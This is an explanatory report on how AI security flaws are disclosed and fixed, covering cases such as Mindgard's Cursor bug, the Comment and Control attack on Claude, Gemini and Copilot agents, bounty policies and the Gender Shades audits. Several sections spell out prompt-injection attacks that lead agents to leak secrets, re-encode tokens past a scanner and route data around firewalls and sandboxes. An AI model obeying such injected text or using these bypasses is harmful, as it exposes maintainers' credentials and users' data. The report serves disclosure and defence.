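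The nine-minute figure in the title of PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* is easy to misread, because it is an average across all 2,517 connectors followed, not a rate for each one. One change every nine minutes for six weeks makes about 6,700 changes, or fewer than three per connector. Nearly two-thirds of the connectors didn't change at all, while Datadog's changed 310 times. Some changes did matter, such as when 21 connectors that could only read data became able to create, edit or delete it. A company that had approved one of them might not have noticed.

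The Next Web argued that in all four cases the model behaved properly and the failure lay in what surrounded it. That is a fair description of the fake clicks, but not of a model whose parameters someone has corrupted or an agent that trusts a stranger's email. Manifold proposed one line of code to reject fake clicks, which would do nothing about a corrupted model. The Next Web also quoted a warning from Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) that people can barely predict how an open model will behave, but left out Semgrep's statement that there is no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used one.

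Others made more errors when they retold the story. The Russian newspaper Vedomosti changed ten training examples to fewer than ten in *Четыре исследования выявили возможности для взлома ИИ-моделей* ("Four studies find ways to hack AI models"). It also attributed The Next Web's argument about a common problem to the researchers, making it seem that four teams had independently reached the same conclusion. Adversa AI, which sells security testing, listed the browser flaw twice in its summary and left out the corrupted model.

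A round-up brings technical work to people who would never read four security blogs. The format is easy to repeat because researchers now publish so many findings that a few will always appear close together. In January 2026, Breached.Company ran a similar story about four AI agent vulnerabilities in five days.

### Publishing after silence

Coordinated disclosure depends on the company answering. Mindgard, a firm that tests AI systems for security flaws, gave up on coordinated disclosure in July 2026 after trying for seven months to get a bug fixed in Cursor, a program for writing code with an AI assistant. Cursor uses Git, a standard tool for tracking changes to code. On Windows, it looked for Git in several places, including the folder the programmer had just opened, and ran any file called git.exe that it found there. Mindgard renamed the Windows calculator git.exe, put it in a project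 and opened the project in Cursor. Cursor kept opening calculators for as long as the project stayed open.

This was an ordinary software bug with a known remedy, so none of the usual difficulties with AI flaws applied. Mindgard's *Cursor 0day* gives the dates:

- **15 December 2025:** Mindgard emails a report to Cursor's security address.
- **15 January 2026:** After Mindgard asks publicly for a contact, Cursor's security chief replies that an automated step had failed. Mindgard resubmits the report through HackerOne, a company that handles bug reports for Cursor.
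- **16 January:** HackerOne closes the report as out of scope, then reproduces the bug and reopens it.
- **February to April:** Mindgard asks for news several times and gets none from Cursor.
- **1 June:** Mindgard tells HackerOne that it plans to publish.
- **14 July:** Mindgard publishes the full details, with no fix available.

Mindgard waited 211 days before publishing, more than twice the customary 90. Cursor responded publicly in *Addressing the recent Mindgard report* (2026), apologising for its slow communication but maintaining that the report was outside its bug bounty because customers are responsible for deciding which projects to open. It recommended a setting called Workspace Trust, which stops unfamiliar projects from running code. Mindgard objected in *Does This Sound Like an Acceptable Zero Day Response?* that this setting is off by default and disables the AI features when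 it restricts a project. Programmers often open a stranger's project to find out whether it is safe, and they don't expect opening it to run anything. In August, Cursor changed the program so that it no longer runs a git.exe from the project folder.

The timing suggests that publicity led to a fix when private reports had not. But from 14 July until the August fix, anyone could read how to attack Cursor users on Windows. Mindgard tried to limit the danger by describing ways to block the file. Three days after publication, the security firm VulnCheck issued a CVE with a severity score of 8.8. A US government note added to the CVE that day recorded a working demonstration but no attacks.

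Some of the publicity overstated the risk. It's FOSS's *Cursor AI's Silence on a Critical Flaw Jeopardizes Millions of Users* repeated Mindgard's figure of more than seven million active users, which includes Mac and Linux users, whom the bug didn't affect. Mindgard also wrote that the attack needs no user interaction. The CVE record, VulnCheck's *Cursor for Windows 3.2.16 RCE via Malicious git.exe in Workspace* (2026), repeats this in its description, but its score counts user interaction as required because someone has to open the project. The record lists only the version that Mindgard last checked, on 30 April, so an administrator reading it in July couldn't tell whether newer versions were safe.

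### A month of bugs

Johann Rehberger put pressure on many companies at once by publishing 29 posts on his blog, Embrace The Red, in August 2025. Most were about AI coding assistants. The blog's *Wrap Up* lists posts on products from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and GitHub, and on smaller products such as Devin and Windsurf.

Rehberger had first reported the flaws privately. In Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs 2025* (2025), he wrote that some companies fixed them within days, while others ignored him for months or stopped replying. The series website, Embrace the Red's *The Month of AI Bugs* (2025), gives accountability as a reason for exposing unresponsive companies. A company that might ignore one critical news story looks worse when its competitors have already fixed the same kind of flaw.

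A series also shows how common a weakness is. By the middle of the month, *The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) listed ten products with classic prompt injection problems. Unlike The Next Web's round-up, Rehberger's series gave each finding its own post, so readers could check one without relying on the rest. The 29 posts don't represent 29 vulnerable products, because four concern Windsurf, three concern Devin, and the last demonstrates an experimental AI virus. Few readers can keep up with a technical post every day, and most will remember the number of posts better than the details.

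### Contests with the companies' consent

In a contest, companies or organisers provide the models and invite people to attack them. At the hacker conference DEF CON in August 2023, 2,244 people tested eight language models, including models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, in about 17,000 conversations. The security company Gray Swan has since run larger competitions online. In one in 2025, participants made 1.8 million attempts to get AI agents to break their rules, and more than 60,000 succeeded. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reported that the competition covered 22 models and 44 scenarios and revealed attack patterns that worked widely.

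Contests record failures as well as successes, so they can provide a success rate, which a conference video can't. In Gray Swan's competition, about one attempt in thirty worked. Participants also don't have to worry about a ban or a lawsuit. But the organisers decide which models to include and what counts as a success, and a test scenario may lack the finished product's safeguards or its mistakes, such as Cursor's git.exe bug, which a contest of this kind would not have found.

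DEF CON's organisers later doubted how much public testing can achieve. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'* summarises a report they produced with the University of Chicago, in which they argue that nobody can properly test a model in public while the documentation of what it should do is so fragmented. Contest organisers can write their own rules for the model, but the results then show how well it follows those rules, which may differ from what its maker intended.

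### Whether to report every prompt injection privately

Bargury thinks coordinated disclosure is the wrong practice for most prompt injections. In *There Is Nothing Responsible About Disclosure Of Every Successful Prompt Injection*, he argues that a company can block one malicious prompt but not the technique, and that researchers often find another prompt the same day. In his view, calling the flaw "fixed" reassures customers without making them safer, and secrecy keeps them from seeing how much risk the company accepted when it made the assistant so powerful.

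Bargury would treat prompt injections like malware. When security companies find a new virus, they share it quickly so that everyone can defend against it, rather than reporting it privately to Microsoft as a flaw in Windows. He does support private reports for design mistakes that a company can correct.

Bargury's own results illustrate the problem. His newsletter lists ChatGPT and Copilot Studio as "fixed" and explains in brackets that the injection he used no longer works. Elad Meged of Novee Security had a similar experience with an Anthropic tool that runs Claude automatically on software projects. He said in Help Net Security's *An AI agent can pass every safety check and still leak secrets* (2026) that he learned from each patch where to look next. Anthropic paid him every time, and he thinks that paying for one bypass after another suggests a problem is closed when it isn't. He acknowledged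 that each patch closed the specific hole he had reported, but said that the attacks got harder to detect with each round. His reports were about how the software around the model decided what to trust, so they fall largely within Bargury's exception.

Attack prompts are harder to publish safely than information about malware. Security companies can share a virus's hash, a short fingerprint that identifies the file but can't be used to rebuild it. A prompt has no equally useful fingerprint, because changing one word produces a different hash. To help others recognise variations, a researcher has to publish the wording, which an attacker can then paste into an email.

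An embargo also has fewer drawbacks for a hosted assistant than for ordinary software. Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak protected every customer at once. Google and OpenAI likewise changed their own APIs before Carlini and colleagues published their extraction attack in March 2024, three months after reporting it. In both cases the companies could block a specific attack, and early publication would have given attackers a few months to use it.

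Bargury is right that a long embargo makes little sense when the company has no fix to prepare. Even then, a researcher can hold back the working prompt for a while and still tell customers what an attacker could reach and how to limit the assistant's access. Customers need that warning to decide whether to connect their email to the assistant, but most have no use for the prompt itself.

### What security firms stand to gain

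Bargury's company, Zenity, sells protection for AI agents, so it benefits when customers believe AI companies can't solve the problem themselves. In the AgentFlayer press release, Zenity's chief executive claimed that attackers were already exploiting such systems, then immediately recommended Zenity's product. The release gave no example of a real attack, and Google told SecurityWeek that criminals rarely used the technique. Zenity's *AgentFlayer* page ends with a button for booking a sales demonstration, and PromptArmor's study ends with an offer to monitor the reader's connectors.

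This commercial interest helps explain why firms choose famous targets, time their announcements for conferences and prefer "zero-click" to a more careful description. People who announce jailbreaks on the day a new model launches also benefit from attention, even if they have nothing to sell. Commercial interest also affects which problems get studied, since a firm has more reason to publicise a danger that its product addresses.

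A finding can be true even if the firm that publishes it stands to profit. HackerOne reproduced the bug Mindgard reported, and journalists with no stake in Manifold's business found the fake-click flaw in Anthropic's code. Companies whose products are criticized also have commercial reasons to play a finding down, as Cursor did when it called the practical risk limited.

A firm can find a real flaw and still overstate its consequences. The start-up Codewall announced that its AI agent had broken into Lilli, McKinsey's internal AI platform, and could read and change a database of 46.5 million chat messages. The Decoder's *Codewall's AI agent hacked an AI recruiter, then impersonated Trump* reports that McKinsey confirmed the flaw and fixed it within a day, but said an investigation had found no unauthorised access to client data. The security analyst Edward Kiledjian thought the attack was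 plausible, but that Codewall had not clearly distinguished between being able to reach data and taking it.

Outsiders can test a security firm's claim that a product has a flaw, but the firm's estimate of how many people are in danger usually rests on its own judgement. Firms also have little reason to publish failed attacks, so their publications can show that an assistant is vulnerable but are a poor guide to how often attacks on it fail.

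## How companies answer reports

A company that learns of a flaw in its AI product usually does one of five things. It may fix the flaw and publish an advisory, which tells customers what was wrong and which versions are safe. It may fix the flaw without telling them. It may change only the documentation, reject the report as out of scope or as describing intended behaviour, or never reply. The same report can lead to more than one of these outcomes. GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting site, once closed a report as a known issue that it couldn't reproduce, then reopened it and paid $500.

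### Public and quiet fixes

Google responded quickly and openly to a report in April 2026. The flaw was in Gemini CLI, a program that lets Google's Gemini model run commands on a computer. Software projects can use it to sort incoming bug reports without human supervision. Pillar Security reported the flaw on 16 April and demonstrated a full attack on Google's own Gemini CLI project four days later. Google had released an advisory and patches by 24 April, according to Hackread's *Google Fixes CVSS 10 Gemini CLI Vulnerability Enabling GitHub Issue-Based RCE*.

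The advisory in OSV's *Gemini CLI* (2026) describes two mistakes. When Gemini CLI ran unattended, it trusted the settings files in whatever folder it was working on, including a malicious settings file in code submitted by a stranger. In a mode that approves every action automatically, it also ignored the details of the customer's list of permitted commands, so a customer who had allowed one harmless command had in effect allowed any command. Google corrected both mistakes and warned that some customers' automated jobs would stop working until the customers changed their settings. It gave the flaw the maximum severity score of 10.

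The official CVE record, MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), followed two months later, on 24 June. It describes only the settings-file mistake, so an administrator who relied only on CVE records would have learned about the problem late and missed half of it.

Anthropic was less open about a flaw in Claude Code, its program for writing code. Claude Code has a network sandbox, which lets a customer list the websites the program may contact. The security researcher Aonan Guan found that an address containing a hidden character could get past this list. The sandbox allowed the address because it ended in an approved name, but the computer stopped reading at the hidden character and connected to the attacker's site.

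Guan reported the flaw on 3 April 2026, and Anthropic marked the report as a duplicate. Guan complains in SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Silently Patches Claude Code Sandbox Bypass* that Anthropic assigned no CVE and left the flaw out of its release notes. Anthropic replied that its own staff had found the flaw, published the corrected code on 27 March and shipped it on 31 March. Both accounts can be true. The corrected code was public, but few customers read code changes, and the rest had no way to learn that their sandbox had been vulnerable since October.

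An earlier flaw in the same sandbox was worse, because a setting meant to block all outside connections allowed all of them. That flaw did get a CVE, but it was assigned to a software library inside Claude Code, not Claude Code itself. Guan says most users don't know the library exists.

With hosted assistants, customers have nothing to install, so a company has less need to explain a fix. Microsoft did not disclose how it patched the 2024 Copilot flaw that let attackers smuggle data out as invisible characters, according to OECD's *Microsoft Copilot Vulnerability Exposed Sensitive Data* (2024). Willison (2026) describes an attack in which a web page got Claude to spell out a user's name, home city and employer by following links one letter at a time. Anthropic said it paid no bounty because it had already found the problem. It then stopped Claude's web-reading tool from following links it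 found on web pages. Researchers usually can't check a claim of earlier discovery, though in the sandbox case Anthropic could point to a dated code change.

### Refusals and silence

A company may agree with every fact in a report and still reject it. The engineer John Russell reported four problems in Microsoft Copilot, including ways to make it reveal its system prompt, the standing instructions a company gives its assistant. TecnetOne reports that Microsoft said none of the four met its criteria for a vulnerability. Companies also argue with researchers about how much a finding matters, as Anthropic did over a jailbreak of its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026.

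Silence is harder to interpret. Cursor's long silence towards Mindgard, for example, began when an automated step failed. Silence towards journalists is even weaker evidence. Schneier (2026), in *AI Coding Agents Are Installing Unknown/Untrusted Code on Corporate Networks*, quotes an account of researchers who traced such installations to agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Nous Research. None of the three had answered requests for comment when the account appeared, but that doesn't show how they treat a report sent to their security teams.

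### Comment and Control

In April 2026 Guan published an attack that three companies had responded to differently. It targeted AI agents that run in GitHub Actions, a service that starts a temporary computer to do a set job whenever something happens in a project. The trigger might be an issue (a bug report or request) or a pull request (a proposed change to the code), and strangers can file either in a public project. The temporary computer often holds the project's secrets, such as API keys and access tokens, which work like passwords for programs.

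Guan called the attack Comment and Control, a pun on the "command and control" channels that criminals use to direct hijacked computers. The attack uses GitHub both to deliver instructions and to send out the stolen secrets, so the attacker needs no server. Guan began with Anthropic's agent and then worked with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University on the other two.

Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review checks pull requests for security flaws. It pasted the title of each pull request directly into Claude's prompt. Guan wrote a title that told Claude to list the programs running on the machine and their settings, which included secrets. Claude did so and posted the result under the pull request as a security finding.

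Google's Gemini CLI Action responds to GitHub issues. The researchers added text disguised as a section of trusted content, which overrode Gemini's safety instructions. Gemini then posted its own API key in a public comment.

GitHub's Copilot Agent was better protected, and Guan had to get past three defences:

1. GitHub removed secrets from the settings of any command that Copilot ran. The program that had started the command still had them, and the command could read that program's settings.
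2. A scanner checked Copilot's work for text that looked like a GitHub token. Guan had Copilot re-encode the output, so the scanner didn't recognise the tokens.
3. A firewall blocked most outside websites. It had to allow GitHub itself, so Copilot saved the encoded file to the project as a proposed change, and the attacker could download it from there.

The file contained four credentials. Guan had put the instructions in a part of the issue that GitHub doesn't display, so a maintainer would see only an innocent request for debugging help. The maintainer still had to assign the issue to Copilot, whereas the attacks on Claude and Gemini could start as soon as a stranger posted something.

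| Agent | First answer | Payment | Change by April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code Security Review (Anthropic) | Accepted as critical | $100 | Blocked one command; added a warning to the documentation |
| Gemini CLI Action (Google) | Accepted | $1,337 | Added safety instructions to the prompt |
| Copilot Agent (GitHub) | Closed as a known issue, later reopened | $500 | Said it was exploring further restrictions |

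Anthropic received its report in October 2025. It asked whether the attack could also steal GitHub tokens, learned that it could, and raised its severity score from 9.3 to 9.4. It paid the $100 in November. Anthropic explained that the tool "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection", according to Guan's post, which is reprinted in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026). GitHub at first saw no significant security risk. Guan then sent it extracts from Copilot's own code, which showed that GitHub had built a filter to prevent this kind of leak. GitHub reopened the report and paid in March, but still described the problem as a known limitation of its design. That month it also published plans for tighter control over secrets and outgoing connections, according to Techzine's *AI agents on GitHub leak API keys via prompt injection*.

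When Guan published on 15 April, none of the three companies had issued a CVE or an advisory. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, customers who have pinned these tools to an old version may never learn that it is unsafe, because vulnerability scanners have no entry to match. Not every project was exposed, since GitHub by default withholds secrets from pull requests from forks, but the maintainers of exposed projects had to discover the problem themselves.

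The changes were also narrow. Guan told SecurityWeek, for *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*, that Google's new instructions left Gemini with the same tools as before. Anthropic had blocked only the command that lists running programs, and Guan pointed out in a post that other commands could read the same secrets from system files. Guan had not tried a complete attack on the altered version.

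Two weeks later, on 29 April, researchers at Microsoft (2026) reported a leak of this kind in a related Anthropic product, Claude Code Action. Anthropic had isolated the commands that Claude ran and removed secrets from their settings, but Claude's file-reading tool worked outside that isolation and could open a system file containing the Anthropic API key. Anthropic blocked access to the sensitive files on 5 May. Microsoft's researchers had treated this leak as a vulnerability, although Microsoft's subsidiary had first dismissed much the same leak in Copilot.

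Microsoft started investigating because it saw people trying prompt injection in public GitHub projects. In a copy of a large documentation project, someone got an AI agent to propose a change that would have stolen visitors' login sessions. Microsoft believes this person was testing which attacks worked before reporting or using them, so the person may have been another researcher.

### Related flaws that did get CVEs

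At Black Hat in August 2026, Elad Meged of Novee Security presented attacks on coding agents from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. He attacked the companies' own GitHub projects with the default settings. Witts (2026) points out in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that the companies couldn't blame a customer's configuration.

Meged's first attack used an option that made an approved command start another program, and Anthropic responded by removing most of the agent's commands. He then found that Claude Code would open files anywhere on the machine if given a command that its programmers had left off a list of restricted ones. According to Arent's notes on the talk, Anthropic replied that this was outside its threat model (the set of attacks it tries to prevent), but that it would be interested in data theft. Meged then showed that the trick could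 be used to steal secrets, and Anthropic closed the channel he had used to get them out.

Meged found another way to extract secrets, using the download counters on Hugging Face, a site where people publish AI models. Claude Code could contact the site without asking permission. Meged created 64 pages there, one for each character a secret might contain, and had Claude spell out the secret by visiting the matching pages in order. After each visit, he checked which page's counter had gone up. ZombieAgent had used web addresses to spell out stolen text in a similar way.

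This last flaw received a CVE. MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), published on 23 June, gives it a severity score of 6.0 and lists version 2.1.163 as the fix. Anthropic had scored Comment and Control at 9.4 and issued no CVE for it, so severity doesn't explain which flaws customers hear about. The Hugging Face flaw may have been treated differently because it was easy to define. Claude Code's list of approved websites was too broad, and a new version corrected it.

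Meged also found the maximum-severity flaw in Google's Gemini CLI, and Google credited him in both the advisory and the CVE. In the third case, one run of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, read a stranger's issue and could leave a file of instructions for a second run, which had more power. OpenAI separated the two runs in its own project, but for other users it only documented the file as untrusted. Underhill (2026), in *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents*, mentions no CVE for Codex and warns that other organisations with similar arrangements may still be vulnerable.

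### A page that people and machines read differently

The security firm LayerX reported a problem that is harder to classify. Its researcher Roy Paz built a web page with a custom font that swaps the shapes of letters. The page's code contains harmless fan fiction about a video game, which the browser renders as tiny, invisible gibberish. The code also contains a short run of gibberish, which the font turns into readable instructions. Following them gives an attacker control of the visitor's computer.

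In December 2025 LayerX asked 11 assistants, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Copilot, whether the page was safe. All of them read the code without displaying the page and said it was safe. Paz exaggerates in describing this as a way to compromise every AI system on the market. LayerX tested only assistants that don't display pages, and those assistants gave bad advice about text they couldn't read but didn't obey any hidden instructions.

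LayerX sent its reports on 16 December. Anthropic closed the one it received the same day, because its policy excludes social engineering and problems with the content of a model's answers. Microsoft accepted its report the next day and asked for the full 90 days. According to Paz, Microsoft was the only company to fix the problem completely. The summary of LayerX's findings says that every company except Microsoft called the attack out of scope. In the fuller account, Google first accepted the report as high priority, then downgraded and closed it. Paz speculates that a fix may have been too much work.

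The companies reasonably argue that the page attacks nobody until a person types in the instructions, and that a scammer could put the same instructions on an ordinary page. But the visitor had asked the assistant whether to trust the page, and the assistant answered confidently after seeing only part of it. A company could fix this by having the assistant compare the code with a picture of the page. An easier fix would be to have the assistant say that it hasn't seen the page as the visitor does.

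Before chatbots were common, researchers had already exploited the gap between what people see and what software reads. In *Bad Characters* (2021), Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues inserted invisible characters into text and swapped letters for identical-looking ones from other alphabets. A single edit could make translation and toxicity-detection systems much less accurate, and three could make most of them useless. The attacks worked on commercial systems from Microsoft and Google. Boucher and colleagues recommended cleaning text before a model reads it, as ordinary software does with its input. That is easier than fixing LayerX's case, because a program can delete an invisible character without knowing what the page looks like.

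### Whether prompt injection is a vulnerability

Companies that reject prompt injection reports often say that injection is a known limitation of language models. Joseph Thacker, a bug bounty hunter, partly agrees in *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*. He argues that injection is usually a way to deliver an attack, and that the flaw is whatever the application then lets the model do.

He gives three examples, all of which begin with a malicious email to someone whose assistant summarises the inbox. The first is the same as Tom's picture trick. In the second, the assistant emails the summary to the attacker, and in the third, it opens a web address with the summary attached. The injected text is almost the same each time, but the fixes differ. The company can fix the first by restricting where pictures come from, the second by asking the user before sending any email, and the third by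 letting the assistant open only addresses the user supplied.

Thacker estimates that this description fits about 95% of cases. His exception is an assistant that reads security logs and decides which events deserve an alert. An attacker who can write to the logs may cause it to ignore a real break-in. The company can't fix this by removing a dangerous permission, because the assistant exists to judge the logs, and having a person check every entry would make the assistant pointless. Thacker would call the injection itself the vulnerability in this case.

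Thacker says bounty programmes have closed separate bugs as duplicates because each report mentioned prompt injection, and that this has cost him and his friends money. He advises researchers to name the fault that the company can fix, such as "unauthorized email sending via AI agent". He stands to gain from this, but it would also help engineers, since fixing a bug that involves pictures doesn't fix one that involves emails.

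By his argument, the flaw that Comment and Control exploits is giving an agent secrets and powerful commands while it reads strangers' text. The researchers agree on the fix, even if they use different names for the flaw. Guan, who calls the problem architectural, recommends giving each agent only the tools and secrets its job requires. Microsoft advises that no agent should combine untrusted text, access to secrets and a way to send data out.

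Companies can accept all this and still say that customers are responsible for the fix. Anthropic and Google don't know which secrets a project contains or how much its maintainers trust contributors. A private team whose members know one another can reasonably give an agent more freedom than a public project can, and limits suited to the public project would hinder that team. Cursor made a similar argument when it said that customers choose which projects to open.

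Critics reply that this exposes users to risks they unknowingly accepted. An opinion piece in The Register made that complaint in April 2026, and The Next Web pointed out that a stolen token does the same damage however the thief got it. Meged's results support the critics. If Anthropic, Google and OpenAI couldn't run their own agents safely on the default settings, a volunteer who maintains a small project is unlikely to do better. A warning in the documentation reaches only people who go back and read it after installing the tool.

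"Prompt injection is unsolved" is a better reason to close a report when no setting or permission would have stopped the attack. Otherwise it is a poor reason, because the company controls the defaults. The two CVEs from June fit both Thacker's account and NVIDIA's view that a CVE belongs to the application around a model. One concerns an overly broad list of websites, and the other a settings file that the program shouldn't have trusted. Both are ordinary software mistakes that a new version could correct.

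### Whether publicity changes products

Publicity seems to have led Cursor to fix its git.exe bug, but whether it also influenced Google is less clear. Google first responded to Comment and Control by giving the model extra instructions, then placed firm limits on Gemini CLI's commands nine days after Guan's post. But it had received a private report from Pillar Security in between, and that report alone could explain the change.

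The best-known attempt to measure the effect of publicity comes from research on bias. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested services from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guess a person's gender from a photograph. They used 1,270 pictures of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. All three services made most of their mistakes on women with darker skin. The researchers sent the results to the companies before publishing them and naming the companies.

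Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 for *Actionable Auditing* (2019). They added Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not named.

| Company | Named in the first audit | Error on darker-skinned women, first audit | Same group, August 2018 | All photographs, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% | 1.6% |
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% | 4.4% |
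| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% | 8.7% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% | 6.6% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. IBM, the worst of the three, still had a lower error rate for this group than the two companies the audit hadn't named. Amazon objected that the researchers had used an outdated version of its service and that guessing gender is a different task from recognising a face.

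The improvement is real, but the comparison can't show how much of it came from publicity. Nobody had run the same test on Amazon and Kairos in the first round, so they may also have improved from a worse start. The comparison covers only five companies, and Buolamwini and Gebru didn't choose at random which to name. The named companies had received private reports before the publicity, and some may already have been working on better versions. They also knew which kinds of photographs their systems had done badly on, so they may have improved most on photographs like those in the test.

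This result is hard to apply to security flaws. Training on more varied photographs can lower an error rate and improve the product, but limiting what an agent may do makes the product less convenient, as Google's customers found when their automated jobs stopped. The benchmark photographs also stayed the same between the two audits, whereas an attacker changes methods after every fix. Anthropic would have passed a repeat of Guan's original test after blocking one command, even though the secrets were still on the machine. A fair repeat audit of an AI agent would have to let researchers look for a new way in, as Meged did three times.

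## Reporting channels, bounties and confidentiality terms

Guan could report the same attack to Anthropic, Google and GitHub because all three had a reporting channel and were willing to pay. More than a third of AI companies have no public channel for reports, and most reporting policies that mention jailbreaks exclude them. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for some jailbreaks, but researchers must first sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) that forbids them to discuss what they find.

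### What the policies accept

Piao and colleagues studied 264 AI companies, starting from lists of AI products kept by Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found no reporting channel for 96 companies, or 36%. Another 21 offered little more than an email address. About 40% of the companies paid for reports, and 16% had a formal policy but paid nothing.

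Only 48 of the 264 companies mentioned AI flaws in their policies, and most of those named only a few kinds. The percentages for particular flaws therefore rest on small numbers:

| Kind of flaw | Policies that accept it | Policies that exclude it | Share accepting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
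| Adversarial examples | 4 | 1 | 80% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 | 27% |
| Hallucination (invented facts) | 1 | 6 | 14% |

The paper's summary gives 17% for hallucination, but its table shows one policy in seven, or 14%. The 90% for model extraction is based on ten companies, nine that accept such reports and one that refuses them. The other 254 don't say whether they accept them. If one more company decided to accept jailbreak reports, the jailbreak figure would rise by nine percentage points.

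Companies accept reports most readily when the policy names the harm instead of the technique. Every policy that mentioned access to data accepted reports of it, while four of the 14 that mentioned prompt injection excluded it. A researcher who used an injected email to read another customer's files could report the finding as either one, so Thacker's advice to name the fault that the company can fix makes sense for researchers who want to be paid.

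Among companies that explained an exclusion, eight said the flaw had no demonstrable effect on security, seven said the model was behaving as expected, and five said such failures were hard to reproduce. Only two, including OpenAI, said they couldn't fix the problem directly.

Thirty-three programmes published what they pay for AI flaws. Twenty used the same scale as for other software. Nine paid more for AI flaws than for most ordinary flaws of similar severity, often because they counted their AI products among their most important assets. Four paid less. No programme offered more for an AI flaw than for the most serious ordinary flaws.

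The first policy to mention AI was Tripadvisor's, which excluded the company's AI product from its bounty in December 2018. Asana, which makes project management software, began considering prompt injection reports in 2020, well before ChatGPT. Few other companies addressed AI in their policies until 2023, when seven made changes. At least 20 did so in 2024 and more than 15 in the first eight months of 2025. Tramèr and colleagues had demonstrated model extraction in 2016, but no company listed it as eligible until Google and Microsoft did in 2023. Companies may have accepted some of these reports earlier under general wording, so the dates show when they made their position clear, not necessarily when they began to fix such flaws.

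### Proactive, silent and restrictive companies

Piao and colleagues divide the companies into three groups, which they call proactive, silent and restrictive.

The 46 proactive companies tell researchers what to do if they find an AI flaw. Nine of them, including Google, Microsoft, Meta and Anthropic, go into detail, with examples of eligible flaws, guides to testing or a separate severity scale for AI. Another 29, such as Amazon and Apple, add AI products or flaws to their existing lists. The other eight, which at the time included OpenAI, direct reports of AI problems to a separate form or address and pay nothing for them. A proactive company may still refuse reports of jailbreaks, as Google and Meta do.

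The 115 silent companies accept security reports but haven't updated their policies for AI. Cursor is one of them, although it has fixed a prompt injection flaw that let an attacker run code on a programmer's computer. About 49 of them use outside platforms such as HackerOne, whose forms let a researcher select an AI flaw even though the company has never said whether it wants such reports.

The label "restrictive" is misleading for the remaining 103 companies, because only seven of them explicitly refuse AI reports. The other 96 have no channel for reports of any kind, and many are probably young firms that haven't set one up yet. Among companies that provide AI models, 8% have no channel, compared with 68% of those that sell platforms for data science and machine learning.

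These differences matter because one company's product often runs on another's model. A researcher who breaks a travel chatbot may not know which model it uses, and the travel company may have no way to pass the report on. Piao and colleagues recommend that such companies either forward reports or say whose model they use.

### Policies compared with incidents and research

Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with 320 incidents in the AI Incident Database that involved companies in their sample. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26% of the incidents and misinformation another 15%. Only 5% of the companies accepted reports about these problems. The policies concentrated on technical attacks, as did the 260 papers on AI security that the researchers collected from four leading conferences. Adversarial examples, poisoning and model extraction accounted for more than half of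 the papers.

Much of this mismatch comes from how people collect the data. The database relies heavily on the press, which is more likely to hear about a racist chatbot than about a stolen model, and security conferences select papers about security. The comparison still shows that someone who sees a chatbot spread false or abusive material usually has no formal way to report it as a flaw, but with data collected this way it can't show that companies spend their bounties on the wrong problems. Piao and colleagues ask companies to collect such reports separately, watch for trends and let outside researchers study the data, but not to pay for the reports.

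### What the largest companies pay for

OpenAI now has three bounties. The oldest covers ordinary security flaws in products such as ChatGPT and Codex. OpenAI's *Security on the path to AGI* announced that the top reward for this bounty would rise from $20,000 to $100,000. In November 2026 the company raised the other rewards. It now pays up to $30,000 for critical flaws and still pays up to $100,000 for exceptional ones. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes bonuses for reliable demonstrations, repeat reporters and tests of new features.

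Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* ("Up to $172,000 for finding a flaw in ChatGPT") points out that OpenAI gave the $172,000 figure as a worked example, so nobody has necessarily received that amount. In another example, the reward for a flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account with one click rises from $6,500 to $51,577.

In March 2026, OpenAI added a safety bounty for AI problems that don't meet its definition of a security flaw (OpenAI, 2026). It covers prompt injection that makes a victim's assistant leak data or do something harmful, if the attack works at least half the time. It also covers leaks of OpenAI's secrets and ways around account bans. SecurityWeek reported that the top reward was $7,500 when the program opened.

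The staff of the two programmes can pass reports to each other, and their decision could greatly affect the researcher's reward. A flaw that lets an attacker take over a ChatGPT account could earn about seven times as much as one that lets an attacker hijack the assistant with an email, even though both may expose the same private messages.

The 50% rule spares OpenAI's engineers from investigating failures they can't reproduce. But the ShadowLeak email, which OpenAI found worked 50% of the time, would only just qualify. An email that worked one time in ten wouldn't qualify, even though a criminal who sent it to 1,000 people whose assistants read it could expect to steal from about 100 of them.

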